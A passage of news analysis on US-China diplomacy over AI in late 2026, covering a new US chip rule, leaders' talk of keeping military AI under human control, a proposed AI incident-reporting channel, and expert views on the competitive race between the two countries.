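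On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States issued its new chip rule, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent afterwards described an understanding on human control of military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appears in no written statement. The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and it isn't clear what came of it. The two leaders are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

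Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the incident channel would need both governments to make companies report serious incidents at home, and then to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A limit on training would need similar reporting, so the channel could be useful preparation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the terms of the example, both countries still see a large advantage to be won, and neither has said publicly how much danger it would accept to win it.
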